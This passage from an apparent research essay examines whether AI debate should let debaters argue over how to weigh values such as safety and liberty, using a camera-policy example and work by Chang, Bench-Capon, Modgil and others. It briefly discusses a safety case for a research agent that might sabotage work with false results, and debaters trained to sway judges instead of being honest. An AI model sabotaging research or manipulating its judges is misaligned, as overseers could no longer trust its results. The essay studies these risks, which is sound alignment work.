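B has gone from joint first to last. A point of safety now stands for half as much as it did, so a careful judge would lower the weight on safety from a half to a third, which would make B and C tie again. The judge might need Bob to point this out. But a strict ban on arguments about weights would forbid his objection that equal weights now favour safety too much.

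Supporters of the ban can reply that a neutral party should fix the format in advance. Each outcome could appear both as lives saved and as lives lost, and half the judges could see the options in reverse order. This would probably remove the crudest tricks, but someone would still have to choose the scales and the values to include.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has worked under a similar rule for decades. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They can describe what two degrees of warming would do and what it would cost to prevent, but they leave governments to decide whether preventing it is worth the cost. The IPCC's almost 200 member governments have very different interests, and they have kept approving its summaries. This suggests that advisers can follow such a rule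 even on a bitterly contested subject, at least in what they openly recommend.

Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the politics of climate science, argued in 2018 that the IPCC influences policy anyway. Many scenarios in its 2014 report kept warming below two degrees by assuming that the world would burn plants for energy on a huge scale and bury the carbon. Hardly anyone was doing this at the time. According to Beck and Mahony, including the technology in so many scenarios helped make it a respectable option.

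The 2014 report also had to weigh the present against the future. When it compared the costs of some scenarios, it discounted them by 5% a year, so a loss of $100 in fifty years counted as about $9. One common reason for discounting is that people will probably be richer by then. But how much their losses should count is partly a question of values, and a government that reads only the totals accepts the report's answer to that question.

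### Responsibility

When a decision reduces people's safety or liberty, they can reasonably expect someone to answer for it. If a debater persuades the judge to adopt a weight, the judge can blame the debater, but punishing an AI system makes little sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine has helped cause an outcome and there may be no person who can fairly take the blame.

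Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome, though most writers on the subject want to close them. He focuses on tragic choices, where people fail a real obligation whatever they do, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People cope with such a choice by telling themselves that it wasn't tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Danaher thinks machines can remove some of the psychological and moral burdens of passing the choice on. He claims only that delegating to them is sometimes worthwhile.

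His argument is persuasive for a hospital that has to allocate ventilators every night, but weaker for the council's decision about the cameras. The council has time to think, and the residents, who have the most to lose, gain nothing when officials feel less guilty. Residents want a reason for the decision and somebody they can vote out.

But this too supports less than a full ban on arguments about weights. A minister who listens to advisers is still answerable for the policy, so a judge who listens to debaters can be answerable for the weights. If a model stands in for the judge, the ban doesn't give the public anyone to hold to account.

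### Chang's Parity Model

Chang has proposed an AI design, known as the Parity Model or Parity Framework, that would let people make the final decision in some choices between values. The machine would make the choice when one option is better and bring people in when the options are on a par. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang considers it unrealistic to restrict machines to giving advice, because algorithms already choose what news people read and who gets a mortgage.

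Ruth Chang says current systems can reach only three conclusions about two options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports that the Parity Model adds a fourth, in which the machine defers to a human. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how this could work in recruitment. The system compares the candidates and alerts the hiring committee if it finds a hard choice. The committee discusses which values matter most in this case and picks someone, and its answer changes how the algorithm handles later cases.

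The range of weights from the camera debate can illustrate that last step, although Chang's own model need not work this way. Suppose the machine accepts weights on safety from 0.45 to 0.6, flags B and C as a hard choice, and the council chooses B. The machine then drops every weight above 0.5, because C wins at those weights. The city must then decide whether to keep phone location records for a year (70 for safety, 45 for liberty) or delete them daily (35 and 80). This would have been another hard choice under the old range, but daily deletion never loses under the new one. The council's choice about cameras therefore leads the machine to order daily deletion without asking anyone.

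Chang also explains why the machine shouldn't flip a coin. She thinks a coin is always permissible when options are incomparable, when it is vague which is better, or when the chooser is uncertain, but never as a way of settling a hard choice. (She sets aside outside reasons for tossing one, such as being in a hurry.) Her claim about uncertainty seems too broad, since someone who doesn't know which of two mushrooms is poisonous should find out before eating either. And if hard choices are cases of vagueness, as some philosophers believe, her rule would let the machine flip a coin.

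The project is at an early stage. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law, a British government grant paid for a one-year study with simplified "toy" models and work on a prototype app that helps people with personal decisions. The abstract of her August 2026 ANU lecture in Canberra, *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, says a symbolic version and one based on language models are both under way.

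Chang told Cherwell in 2026 that AI will "definitely" become misaligned if developers continue on their present course, and that alignment requires systems to recognise hard choices. She expects the fix to be expensive. Toy models can't support such a strong prediction about misalignment. Wang also points out that ordinary computer programs have never recognised hard choices, and people seem content to use them. So Chang needs to explain what goes wrong when AI systems don't recognise them either. The comparison with parents is part of her answer, but it applies much better to careers than to most decisions made with software.

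Wang also objects on practical grounds that a self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous. Speed matters less in policy debates, where a council can take months to decide, but it becomes a problem again if a developer wants to train a model on millions of such debates.

### Settling a choice by commitment

A person handed a hard choice faces the same difficulty as the machine, since neither option is better and the person may have no settled weight to apply. A judge who finds any weight from 0.45 to 0.6 acceptable can't pick between B and C by consulting their own values, and may choose whichever option they read about last.

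Chang thinks that when the reasons that come from the options run out, people can create new ones by committing to an option. In an example from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, someone could share their life with Tom, Dick or Harry, who are all on a par. By committing to Harry, they make him the best partner for them. If they instead "drift", choosing Harry intentionally but without commitment, he remains on a par with the others. Chang believes that what people do in hard choices shapes the values they have afterwards, and that machines can't do this for them.

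If she is right, a weight becomes correct for a judge when that judge commits to it, but gains no special standing when a debater urges it. That would fill the gap in the argument from the absence of truth.

The obvious objection is that commitment looks arbitrary. If the reasons don't settle whether to choose Harry or Tom, committing to Harry resembles a coin toss followed by loyalty to the result. Commitment also resembles Raz's appeal to a desire for a pear, which Chang rejected because a relevant desire should have counted from the start. She can reply that a commitment, unlike the desire, didn't exist at the start, which seems fair. But the commitment explains only why Harry is the better choice afterwards, not why the person committed to him.

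A more serious problem for AI debate is that the judge is often choosing for other people. Committing to Harry gives someone a reason to come home to Harry, but it doesn't give their neighbours one. Likewise, a judge's commitment to liberty doesn't obviously give a reason to a resident who would have preferred more safety. An elected council might be able to commit on behalf of a city, as a hiring committee can for a firm, but a stranger whom an AI company pays to judge debates can't. So commitment, like authority, supports leaving the weights to a judge who has some standing to speak for those affected.

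The machine would also have to detect whether a choice was a commitment. In Wang's example, someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or thought hard and come to prefer it, and the choice looks the same in each case. If the council chose B only because the meeting was running late, the machine would be wrong to delete the phone records on the council's behalf.

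### Excluding value questions altogether

The strictest way to keep debaters away from the weights is to ask them only questions that involve none. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, written mainly at UK AISI, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The paper limits the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgments. One sample question is which rule a program should use for caching context.

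The exclusion fits the rest of Buhl and colleagues' argument, in which they try to show that the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. A choice between B and C may have no wrong answer to count. They also prefer questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias.

The drawback of leaving questions of policy and ethics out of debate training is that the safety case gives no assurance about them. People will still ask AI systems those questions, so the developer will have to shape the answers in some other way. That method will also put weights on competing values, perhaps with no opponent to challenge them.

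It may also be hard to keep values out of the research itself. In the plan, a second copy of the system helps developers prioritise research directions, while the company monitors the questions to keep them within scope. But if one project would make today's models slightly safer and another might prevent a disaster in ten years, choosing between them means weighing present against future welfare, even if the question sounds technical. The exclusion is still a sensible place to start. Buhl and colleagues call their work a sketch and don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

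### Whose weights the system learns

So far, leaving the weights to the judge has meant that one person decides one case. But once a model trained on the judges' verdicts takes over the judging, a weight of 0.45 can affect the advice given to people who would never have chosen that weight.

UK AISI notes that the simulated judge could represent an average or a sample of several people. The choice between them matters little on factual questions, where all the judges are aiming at the same answer, but it can decide the result when judges weigh values. Suppose six judges give safety a weight of 0.45 and four give it 0.6. Their average is 0.51, and at that weight C beats B by 60 to 59.4, although six of the ten judges would choose B. If the simulation copies one of the ten at random for each debate, B wins 60% of the time, and training favours the debater who defends B. Neither method is a mistake,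 but a developer has to pick one, and that choice matters more than any single judge's opinion.

Often nobody deliberately chooses the weights. Wang gives the example of self-driving cars, which combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one score. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios until the car drives well, and no one claims that the result is a defensible view of how to distribute risk. Spizzirri worries about values that stop changing in response to the people they affect. If a judge later reconsiders how much liberty matters, a model that has already finished learning from that judge will still apply the old weighting.

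Developers could publish who the judges were and how they combined their verdicts, which would at least let people object. A more thorough solution would keep the weights out of training. Debates would teach the model to estimate the six scores accurately, and each council or user would then apply their own weights. This is probably the most defensible form of the view, because whoever sets the weights also has to live with them or answer for them. It would disappoint anyone who wanted a yes or no on whether to install the cameras. Spizzirri objects that asking a person about every decision doesn't scale, and someone with no settled weights would get six numbers and little help in using them.

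## The case for letting debaters argue over the weights

The case for letting debaters argue over the weights starts with the fact that people can give reasons for how much they care about something. A judge who gives safety a weight of 0.52 can usually say why, and the reasons may be good or bad. If nobody has asked for those reasons, the weight could as easily be a prejudice as a considered value, and the judge may not know which. Hearing the arguments might help people more if they have no settled weights.

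Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. Much AI research instead takes preferences as a starting point and tries to measure and satisfy them. Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, would allow even a proper taste for cruelty if it were consistent, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the theory requires preferences to fit together but doesn't restrict which ones are acceptable.

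This supports asking judges for their reasons, but it doesn't show that a debate is the place to do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

### Reflective equilibrium

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell want debate to aim for a better answer than a judge's first one. They suggest defining an aligned answer as the one a person would give at reflective equilibrium, without biases or limits on knowledge and time.

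On this definition, if a judge gives a weight of 0.52 today but would give 0.45 after enough reflection, 0.45 is the better guide to what that judge values, and an argument that moves the judge towards it improves the verdict. The debate then has a target, the weight the judge would reach after reflection, even if no single weight is correct for everyone. Irving and Askell accordingly think that asking "Do you prefer A or B?" may be less accurate than asking it in light of a particular argument.

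Philosophers more often use "reflective equilibrium" to mean a method John Rawls made famous, in which a person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and adjusts whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Much of what debaters can usefully say about a weight follows this pattern.

Irving and Askell have doubts about their own definition, citing the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone shell. If he is right, removing a person's errors might not uncover a definite opinion. The order of the arguments could also matter. A judge might settle at 0.55 after hearing first from victims of violent crime, but at 0.45 after hearing first from people the police had wrongly arrested. There would then be two answers to what the judge would think after reflection, and each debater would try to steer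 the judge towards the one that favoured their side.

Debate already covers more than facts about the outside world. In the holiday example, "You prefer too hot to too cold" is a claim about the judge's weights, and Irving and Askell list pointing out the judge's biases among the things debaters may do. Most people know whether they prefer heat to cold, however. "You care more about liberty than safety" has the same form, but it may become true of the judge only after a debater argues for it.

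### Four ways to challenge a weight

Suppose the judge in the camera debate announces a weight of 0.52 on safety. The court-order option C then beats the no-camera option B by 60 to 58.8. Alice defends C and Bob defends B. Since everyone accepts the scores, Bob can win only by getting the weight below 0.5.

Bob could start by arguing that a weight of 0.52 on safety is inconsistent with the judge's record. Suppose the judge once ruled that the city should delete phone location records daily (35 for safety, 80 for liberty) instead of keeping them for a year (70 for safety, 45 for liberty). At a weight of 0.52, keeping the records totals 58 and deleting them totals 56.6, so a judge with that weight would have kept them. The judge can check this by looking up the old verdict and doing the sums.

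Alice has several honest replies. The judge may have had good reasons to change their mind, or may now regret the earlier verdict, since the judge can't tell from the inconsistency alone which judgment should change. A point of safety may also have meant something different in the two debates, which the judge can check if someone wrote down how the scales worked. Or the judge may accept any weight from 0.45 to 0.6, in which case neither option was better in either debate, and choosing liberty the first time and safety the second was not a mistake.

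That last reply fails against some records. Suppose the judge had also rejected police drones that would have added 40 points of safety at a loss of 30 points of liberty. Choosing C over B gains 30 points of safety and loses 30 points of liberty. Reversing both decisions would give the city 10 more points of safety and the same amount of liberty. As long as the points mean the same thing in both cases, nobody who cares about safety can defend that pair of choices, whether they have one weight or a range of them.

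Alice might reply that the judge already lets the police search a home with a warrant, and that option C only requires the same safeguard. A good rebuttal identifies a difference between the cases and shows that it matters. Bob could say that a warrant affects one household, whereas cameras film everybody before the police have any suspect.

The judge can test whether this difference matters by imagining that the post office copied everyone's letters and the police could read the copies only with a warrant. If that seems much worse than an ordinary search, Bob has found a difference that the judge cares about. If it doesn't, Alice's comparison stands. The judge can verify that the debaters have described warrants and cameras correctly, but no record can show whether the judge's reaction to the letters is right.

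Bob might instead accuse the judge of bias, claiming that the judge gives up liberty easily because the cameras would mostly watch a poorer neighbourhood. He could ask whether the judge would keep the same weight if the cameras were on the judge's own street. If the judge would, Alice has a sound answer. She could also argue that the supposed bias is partly knowledge. A judge whose brother was mugged may care more about safety for that reason, but may also understand better what crime does to people.

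Judges can't easily check this by looking inward, because people are often wrong about what influences them. A developer could do better by showing the two versions to different judges and comparing their weights. Irving and Askell propose a similar test based on a study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 CVs to employers under randomly chosen names. Whether the name sounded white or African American affected the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to see whether some people drop the prejudice once an argument based on the name sounds openly racist. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on a name. Unlike the employers in the original study, however, judges in a debate would know they were taking part in an experiment.

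Accusations of bias are also easy to make. Almost every weight has some personal history behind it, so Alice could make the same kind of accusation if the judge moved to 0.48.

Arguing over the weights can expose double counting. Bob could ask why the judge gave safety a weight of 0.52 and not 0.48. Suppose the judge answers that safer streets also make people freer, because they can go out at night. The liberty scores may already include that freedom, and if so, the judge has counted it twice. Removing the second count returns the weight to 0.48, and B wins by 61.2 to 60.

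Alice can rebut the charge of double counting by showing that the liberty scores cover only freedom from surveillance. This charge is the easiest of these to check, because the judge can settle it by reading the list of what each score includes. But someone has to write that list first, and the debaters have to agree on it along with the scores.

Most weights rest on more than one reason, which creates a problem for the usual rules of AI debate. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's points, because that keeps debates short. But refuting one of five reasons for a weight may barely change it. For cases built from many pieces of weak evidence, they suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point. The rules could likewise make Alice say how much of the 0.52 depends on each reason. If she says that going out at night accounts for 0.04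 of it, everyone can see how much the weight changes when Bob refutes that reason.

### Letting the audience's priorities decide

Computer scientists have built formal models of arguments like these. In an influential model by Phan Minh Dung, arguments attack one another, and a person may accept an argument only if an accepted argument defeats each of its attackers. This works for factual disputes, but Bench-Capon (2003) argues in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* that disputes in law and ethics also depend on how people rank values. People may all accept that higher taxes promote equality, that lower taxes promote enterprise, and that equality and enterprise are both good, yet disagree about taxes because they rank the two values differently.

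Bench-Capon therefore labels each argument with the value it promotes. An "audience" is a ranking of the values. One argument defeats another if it attacks it and the audience doesn't rank the other argument's value higher. Three arguments about when the police may search the camera footage show how this works:

- **Privacy (liberty):** if officers can search freely, they can follow people who have done nothing wrong.
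- **Kidnapping (safety):** officers should search freely, because waiting for a court order would cost more lives than any misuse of the cameras.
- **Stalking (safety):** officers should need a court order, because some would use the cameras to stalk people.

The privacy argument attacks the kidnapping argument, which attacks the stalking argument. For an audience that ranks liberty first, the privacy argument defeats the kidnapping argument. Nothing then defeats the stalking argument, so this audience requires a court order. An audience that ranks safety first can accept the privacy argument's claim about officers following people without letting it defeat the kidnapping argument. The kidnapping argument then defeats the stalking argument, since both concern safety, so this audience lets officers search freely.

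Both audiences accept the privacy argument. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it and "subjectively acceptable" if only some do. His longer example is about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. One side argues that life comes first, and the other that taking her property wrongs her unless he pays her back. Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it, whether the audience ranks life or property higher. If someone adds that nobody should die because they are poor, and so Hal needn't pay, the duty to pay depends on the ranking, but the permission to take the insulin still doesn't.

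So debaters who disagree about which value matters more can sometimes still reach a conclusion that every judge should accept. Bench-Capon also treats facts as a value that every audience must rank highest, because ranking life above the facts would be wishful thinking. For example, if Hal had checked that Carla had plenty of insulin, nobody could object that he was endangering her life.

The model only captures how an audience ranks values, though, and the camera dispute is about how much of one to trade for another. For an audience that ranks safety first, even a tiny gain in safety outweighs a huge loss of liberty. The model can't represent a judge who would give up ten points of liberty, but not fifty, for ten points of safety, and it can't distinguish a weight of 0.52 from one of 0.9.

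### Arguing about the priorities themselves

Each of Bench-Capon's audiences has a fixed ranking of values, which the debate cannot change. Modgil (2009), in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, extends Dung's model to let people argue about preferences too. In this extension, a preference is itself an argument, and it attacks the attack it is meant to block.

Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, illustrate this with a conversation about the weather in London. One person says it will be dry because the BBC forecasts sunshine, and the other says it will be wet because CNN forecasts rain. These arguments attack each other, and neither wins. The first person adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, which stops the CNN forecast from defeating the BBC one. The second replies that, according to statistics, CNN is more accurate,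 so the two preferences now conflict. The second person then argues that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. This stops the first preference from defeating the second, so the CNN forecast wins.

A dispute about values can follow the same steps. The claim that safety matters more than liberty would stop the privacy argument from defeating the kidnapping argument, and the opposite claim would conflict with the first. Bob could then break the tie by pointing to the judge's earlier verdicts in favour of liberty. Alice could answer that the city had hardly any crime when the judge gave those verdicts. Modgil and Bench-Capon cite the philosopher John Searle, who holds that people more often arrive at their priorities by reasoning than start with them.

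Their model can also show how much a debater needs to establish. Modgil and Bench-Capon describe a game in which one player defends an argument and the other attacks it. If every audience accepts the argument, the defender can win without ranking the values. If only some audiences accept it, the defender has to commit to a ranking, but the opponent doesn't have to agree with it. Someone defending the privacy argument could therefore refuse to say whether liberty matters more than safety, while someone defending the court order on the grounds of stalking would have to say that it does.

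This doesn't guarantee an answer, because if nobody can break the tie between two rankings, the model doesn't choose between the two positions. Even in the weather example, someone who trusts instinct over statistics could keep arguing. Modgil's extension shows that arguments about priorities can have a clear logical structure and that attacking a weight isn't nonsense, but it can't show that one weight is correct.

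### Weighing in competitive debating

Student debaters argue about priorities all the time. They call it weighing, and it means explaining why their points matter more than their opponents' points. A debater might say that a harm is larger, more likely, or harder to undo. In the camera debate, Bob might argue that a lost liberty deserves extra weight because cities rarely take cameras down once they have installed them. (Alice should then check that the liberty scores don't already reflect this.)

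Debating organisations discourage judges from supplying these comparisons themselves. Under the World Universities Debating Championship's judging manual, WUDC (2023), judges consider how central an argument was to the debate and how well the speakers explained why it mattered, not how important they personally think it is. Judges are meant to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news, has no settled view on the topic and sees through tricks. This is meant to keep the result from depending as much on who the judges are as on how well the teams debate.

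*Adjudicating a CARD Debate*, a guide to a format in which only evidence from a set library counts, also tells judges to use the students' weighing if there is any, and otherwise to rely on clarity, logic and accurate evidence. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of judges' statements, Bob Becker says he tries not to intervene, but if the debaters leave him on his own, he will "pick the issues I think are important".

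Several moves available to Alice and Bob are standard under the WUDC rules. Speakers can appeal to widely shared moral intuitions, or show that an opponent's argument has unacceptable implications. Judges always count inconsistency against a team, and a team can't get credit for two arguments that exclude each other. Speakers may also appeal to emotion to show why an outcome matters, but judges should give little credit to emotion alone.

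This long practice suggests that people can argue about priorities in an orderly way, and that judges can at least try to set their own views aside. It gives less support for using the results to guide a city. WUDC debates are meant to be fair contests between teams, so a judge can properly reward the better case for a policy the judge would never vote for. In AI debate, the verdict also trains a model to answer questions. If Alice proposes a weight of 0.9 and Bob forgets to object, a judge who relies entirely on the debaters' weighing would teach the model that 0.9 was acceptable. WUDC judges limit this risk by giving little credit to wildly implausible claims, but that would not rule out either 0.52 or 0.48, since both are plausible.

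Student debaters also have to defend the side they are given, whereas AI debaters can choose their answers, so one that expects to lose the argument about liberty can switch to C. Irving and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage because no debater has to defend a falsehood. But it also lets both debaters choose the option that suits the judge's existing weights, in which case neither challenges those weights.

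### Whether an honest debater has an advantage

The main objection is still that debate relies on lies being hard to defend, so honesty has no advantage if a weight is neither true nor false. In that case, training will favour whichever of Alice and Bob is better at persuading the judge.

Debaters don't have to move the judge far. Raising the weight from 0.48 to 0.52 turns a 1.2-point win for B into a 1.2-point win for C. A debater gets the full reward however narrow the win, so a shift the judge might not even notice earns as much as proving that the other option would be a disaster. Irving and colleagues worry about a related weakness called belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They expect the best debaters to learn strategies that affect this bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and do harm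 if it isn't. They also leave open whether debate can lead people to give up mistaken moral sentiments.

Defenders of arguing about weights can reply that debaters don't need to know the true weight if they can find mistakes in how the judge reached one. Bob may be unable to prove that 0.52 is wrong, but he can prove that its main support is already counted in the liberty scores. He can also show that two of the judge's decisions together give up safety for nothing. He needs only a list or a few sums to make these points, but anyone answering them must find a real difference between the cases or an error in his account. So an inconsistent weighting is probably easier to expose than to defend, much as a lie is supposed to be easier to refute than to tell.

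A debater can mislead a judge by choosing which true statements to make. If the judge has decided a hundred cases, Bob will mention the ones that favour liberty, but Alice can mention the others, and together they can work out what the whole record implies. Daily deletion of phone records makes sense only if the weight on safety is at most 0.5. Suppose the judge also approved bag searches at stations, which added 30 points of safety and cost 20 points of liberty. That makes sense only if the weight is at least 0.4. A judge who stands by both decisions must use a weight between 0.4 and 0.5, and C doesn't beat B anywhere in that range. Bob can therefore win without persuading the judge to adopt any particular weight.

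Consistency is a limited test of a judge's weighting. A judge who was prejudiced in the first case can be consistently prejudiced in the next ninety-nine, and a strict rule about following earlier verdicts would make the prejudice harder to correct. The judge must be free to withdraw an old decision instead of changing the new one. Many different weightings can also be consistent with the same record. If the record had allowed any weight from 0.45 to 0.6, neither Alice nor Bob could have won by citing it.

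These points support a narrower right to argue about the weights. Debaters could challenge a weight by showing that it conflicts with the judge's other decisions or counts a benefit twice, and the judge would decide what to revise. They could also offer parallel cases, as long as the opponent may change the details to test them. It would be safer to test for bias in experiments with several judges than to accuse one judge of it. Debaters could not simply urge the judge to care more about safety.

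The rule would be hardest to enforce for parallel cases, because a moving story about one victim can easily pass for a comparison. It would also require the debaters to stop once the judge's weights were consistent and nothing had been counted twice, even if one more story would lower the judge's weight from 0.52 to 0.48.

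## The case for showing what each weighting implies

A judge whose weights are consistent may still not know whether safety deserves a weight of 0.48 or 0.52. On the third view, the debaters may dispute what follows from a weight, but not which weight is right. Alice can claim that anyone who gives safety 0.52 should choose the court-order option C, and Bob can check her arithmetic. The judge still supplies the weight, but first sees how much the decision depends on it. As on the first view, the developer would have to reward debaters for claims that survive challenge, whichever option the judge then picks.

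### The thresholds in the camera debate

Liberty gets whatever weight safety doesn't, so each option's total depends only on w, the weight on safety:

- A (cameras everywhere): 80w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 60w
- B (no cameras): 30w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 60w
- C (court order only): 60w + 60(1 − w) = 60

B and C tie when 90 − 60w = 60, which gives w = 0.5. A and C tie when 20 + 60w = 60, which gives w = 2/3. So B is best below 0.5, C is best between 0.5 and 2/3, and A is best above 2/3. (A and B tie at about 0.58, but C beats them both there, so that tie matters only if the city rules out C.)

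The judge therefore only needs to say which side of each threshold they are on, without naming an exact weight. Each threshold corresponds to a trade. Moving from B to C gains 30 points of safety and costs 30 points of liberty, which is worthwhile if the judge's weight on safety is above 0.5. Moving from C to A gains 20 points of safety and costs 40 points of liberty, which is worthwhile only above 2/3. Two judges at 0.52 and 0.65 disagree quite a lot about liberty, but they don't need to settle their disagreement because both choose C. A judge who finds both 0.45 and 0.6 acceptable still has to choose between B and C, because the 0.5 threshold falls within that range.

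### Attacking a false map

Suppose Alice claims that C is best at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. Bob can refute her with a single weight, 0.45, where B beats C by 63 to 60. A debater defending A could pick 0.68, where A totals 60.8. If Bob claims that B stays ahead up to 0.55, Alice can answer with 0.54, where B has only 57.6. If Bob leaves C off the map and says that anyone below 0.58 should choose B, Alice can put C back.

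These disputes suit debate because a false map is wrong at some weight, and the judge can check that weight with a few sums. Each option's total also changes linearly with the weight, so an option that wins at two weights wins at every weight in between, and the judge can tell that any map showing otherwise contains a mistake.

Published maps contain mistakes. A British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), has an example with four options and four criteria. When the weight on the second criterion rises from 50% to 60%, the third option overtakes the first by 83 to 82.5. But the third option's score on the first criterion is 40 in one table and 80 in later ones, with no explanation. With a score of 40, it would total 75, and the first option would win under both weightings. The numbers are illustrative, so the mistake did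 no harm, but a debater rewarded for finding errors would probably have caught it.

### How much of the map each option wins

A map can also show what share of weightings favours each option. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) proposed a method for this called stochastic multiobjective (later "multicriteria") acceptability analysis. It works out which weights would make each option the best, so the people deciding don't have to state their own weights first, as most methods require. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, B is best in 1/2 of cases, A in 1/3 and C in 1/6.

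These shares make C look like the weakest option. Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), in *SMAA-2*, saw that counting only first places can favour extreme options that lack majority support, so they extended the method to every rank:

| Option | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cameras everywhere | 1/3 | 1/12 | 7/12 |
| B: no cameras | 1/2 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| C: court order only | 1/6 | 5/6 | never |

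C is never last, while A and B are each last under a large share of the weightings, so C is a natural compromise for a council whose members can't agree on a weight. The method can also use partial information about preferences. If the council rules out weights below 0.45 and above 0.6, C wins in two thirds of the remaining range and B in one third.

People have tried the method on real decisions. *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, from the European drug safety project IMI PROTECT, lists three case studies that weighed the benefits and risks of medicines, including the blood thinner warfarin. It describes the ranked results as simple to interpret, although producing them takes more mathematics and computing.

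Assuming that all weights are equally likely is a value choice, even though it sounds neutral. It gives someone who cares nothing about liberty as much say as someone who cares about both values equally. If we leave out weightings that give either value less than 0.2, B still wins half the time, but C rises to 28% and A falls to 22%. We could instead assume that a point of safety is worth anywhere from 0 to 4 points of liberty, with every rate in that range equally likely. A then wins half the time, and B and C win a quarter each. No fact about cameras determines which of these assumptions we should use.

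Readers can also easily mistake the shares for the probability that an option is right, or for a prediction of a vote. If every resident's weight lay between 0.52 and 0.6, all of them would choose C, even though C wins in only a sixth of the full range. The thresholds don't depend on how likely each weight is, so debaters would do better to report the thresholds and leave out the shares, or at least to let the opponent recalculate the shares under a different assumption about how likely each weight is.

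### A weight means nothing without its scale

Even the thresholds depend on how the city scores each value, just as the totals did when Alice proposed a new safety scale. Suppose the city keeps the original safety scores but scores liberty out of 50 instead of 100, which halves every liberty score. A judge who keeps a weight of 0.45 on safety now gets a different answer:

| Option | Safety | Liberty, old scale | Liberty, new scale | Old total at w = 0.45 | New total at w = 0.45 |
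|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cameras everywhere | 80 | 20 | 10 | 47 | 41.5 |
| B: no cameras | 30 | 90 | 45 | 63 | 38.25 |
| C: court order only | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 43.5 |

The winner changes from B to C, and B drops to last place. The thresholds move from 1/2 and 2/3 to 1/3 and 1/2. If all weights are equally likely, A now wins half the time instead of a third, and B wins a third of the time instead of half.

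To express the same values on the new scale, the judge would have to lower the weight on safety to about 0.29, and B would win again by 40.6 to 38.7. People therefore learn little from a judge who says "I give safety 0.45" unless they also know how large the points are, and they learn even less from one who says only that safety matters less than liberty.

The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which people judge how much the swing from the worst option to the best matters on each scale. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* illustrates it with a family choosing a car. Safety is important to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps them choose. In the guide's method, people give 100 to the swing that matters most and rate the others against it, so one that matters half as much gets 50.

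In the camera debate, safety swings from 30 under B to 80 under A, and liberty from 20 under A to 90 under B. Suppose the judge thinks the liberty swing matters more, and rates it 100 and the safety swing 60. A point of safety is then worth 60/50 = 1.2 and a point of liberty 100/70 ≈ 1.43, which gives safety a weight of about 0.46, so B wins. If the city halves the liberty scores, the swing runs from 10 to 45, but it still represents the same change in people's lives. The judge has no reason to change either rating, and B still wins.

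The debaters can show which option is best under every weighting this way. B is best if the safety swing matters less than about 71% as much as the liberty swing, A is best if the liberty swing matters less than 70% as much as the safety swing, and C is best otherwise. Changing the units does not change these figures.

Swing weights depend on which options are available. If the city drops A, safety swings only from 30 to 60 and liberty from 60 to 90, so the judge has to set the weights again. People also make mistakes when they state weights, even when the question is asked well. But if people in the guide's workshops can't agree on a weight, the organisers record the dispute and later test whether it would change the ranking, which is close to what debaters would do under the third view.

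### Looking for an option that wins across the range

A map can also show what a better proposal would need to achieve. Suppose a judge accepts any weight on safety from 0.45 to 0.6. The best existing total is B's 63 at 0.45 and C's 60 at 0.6. Alice might propose cameras at stations only, with a court order for every search, and both sides might agree that this scores 55 for safety and 72 for liberty. It would total 64.35 at 0.45 and 61.8 at 0.6, so it would win at every weight the judge accepts. The judge would no longer have to choose between B and C, although the new proposal is less safe than C and less free than B.

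Irving and Askell recommend something similar in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. When an answer depends on a disagreement between people, they suggest that an AI system choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or return the question to people for more discussion. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback. Inaction works better as a fallback for a system about to do something drastic than for the city, where doing nothing means choosing option B, no cameras.

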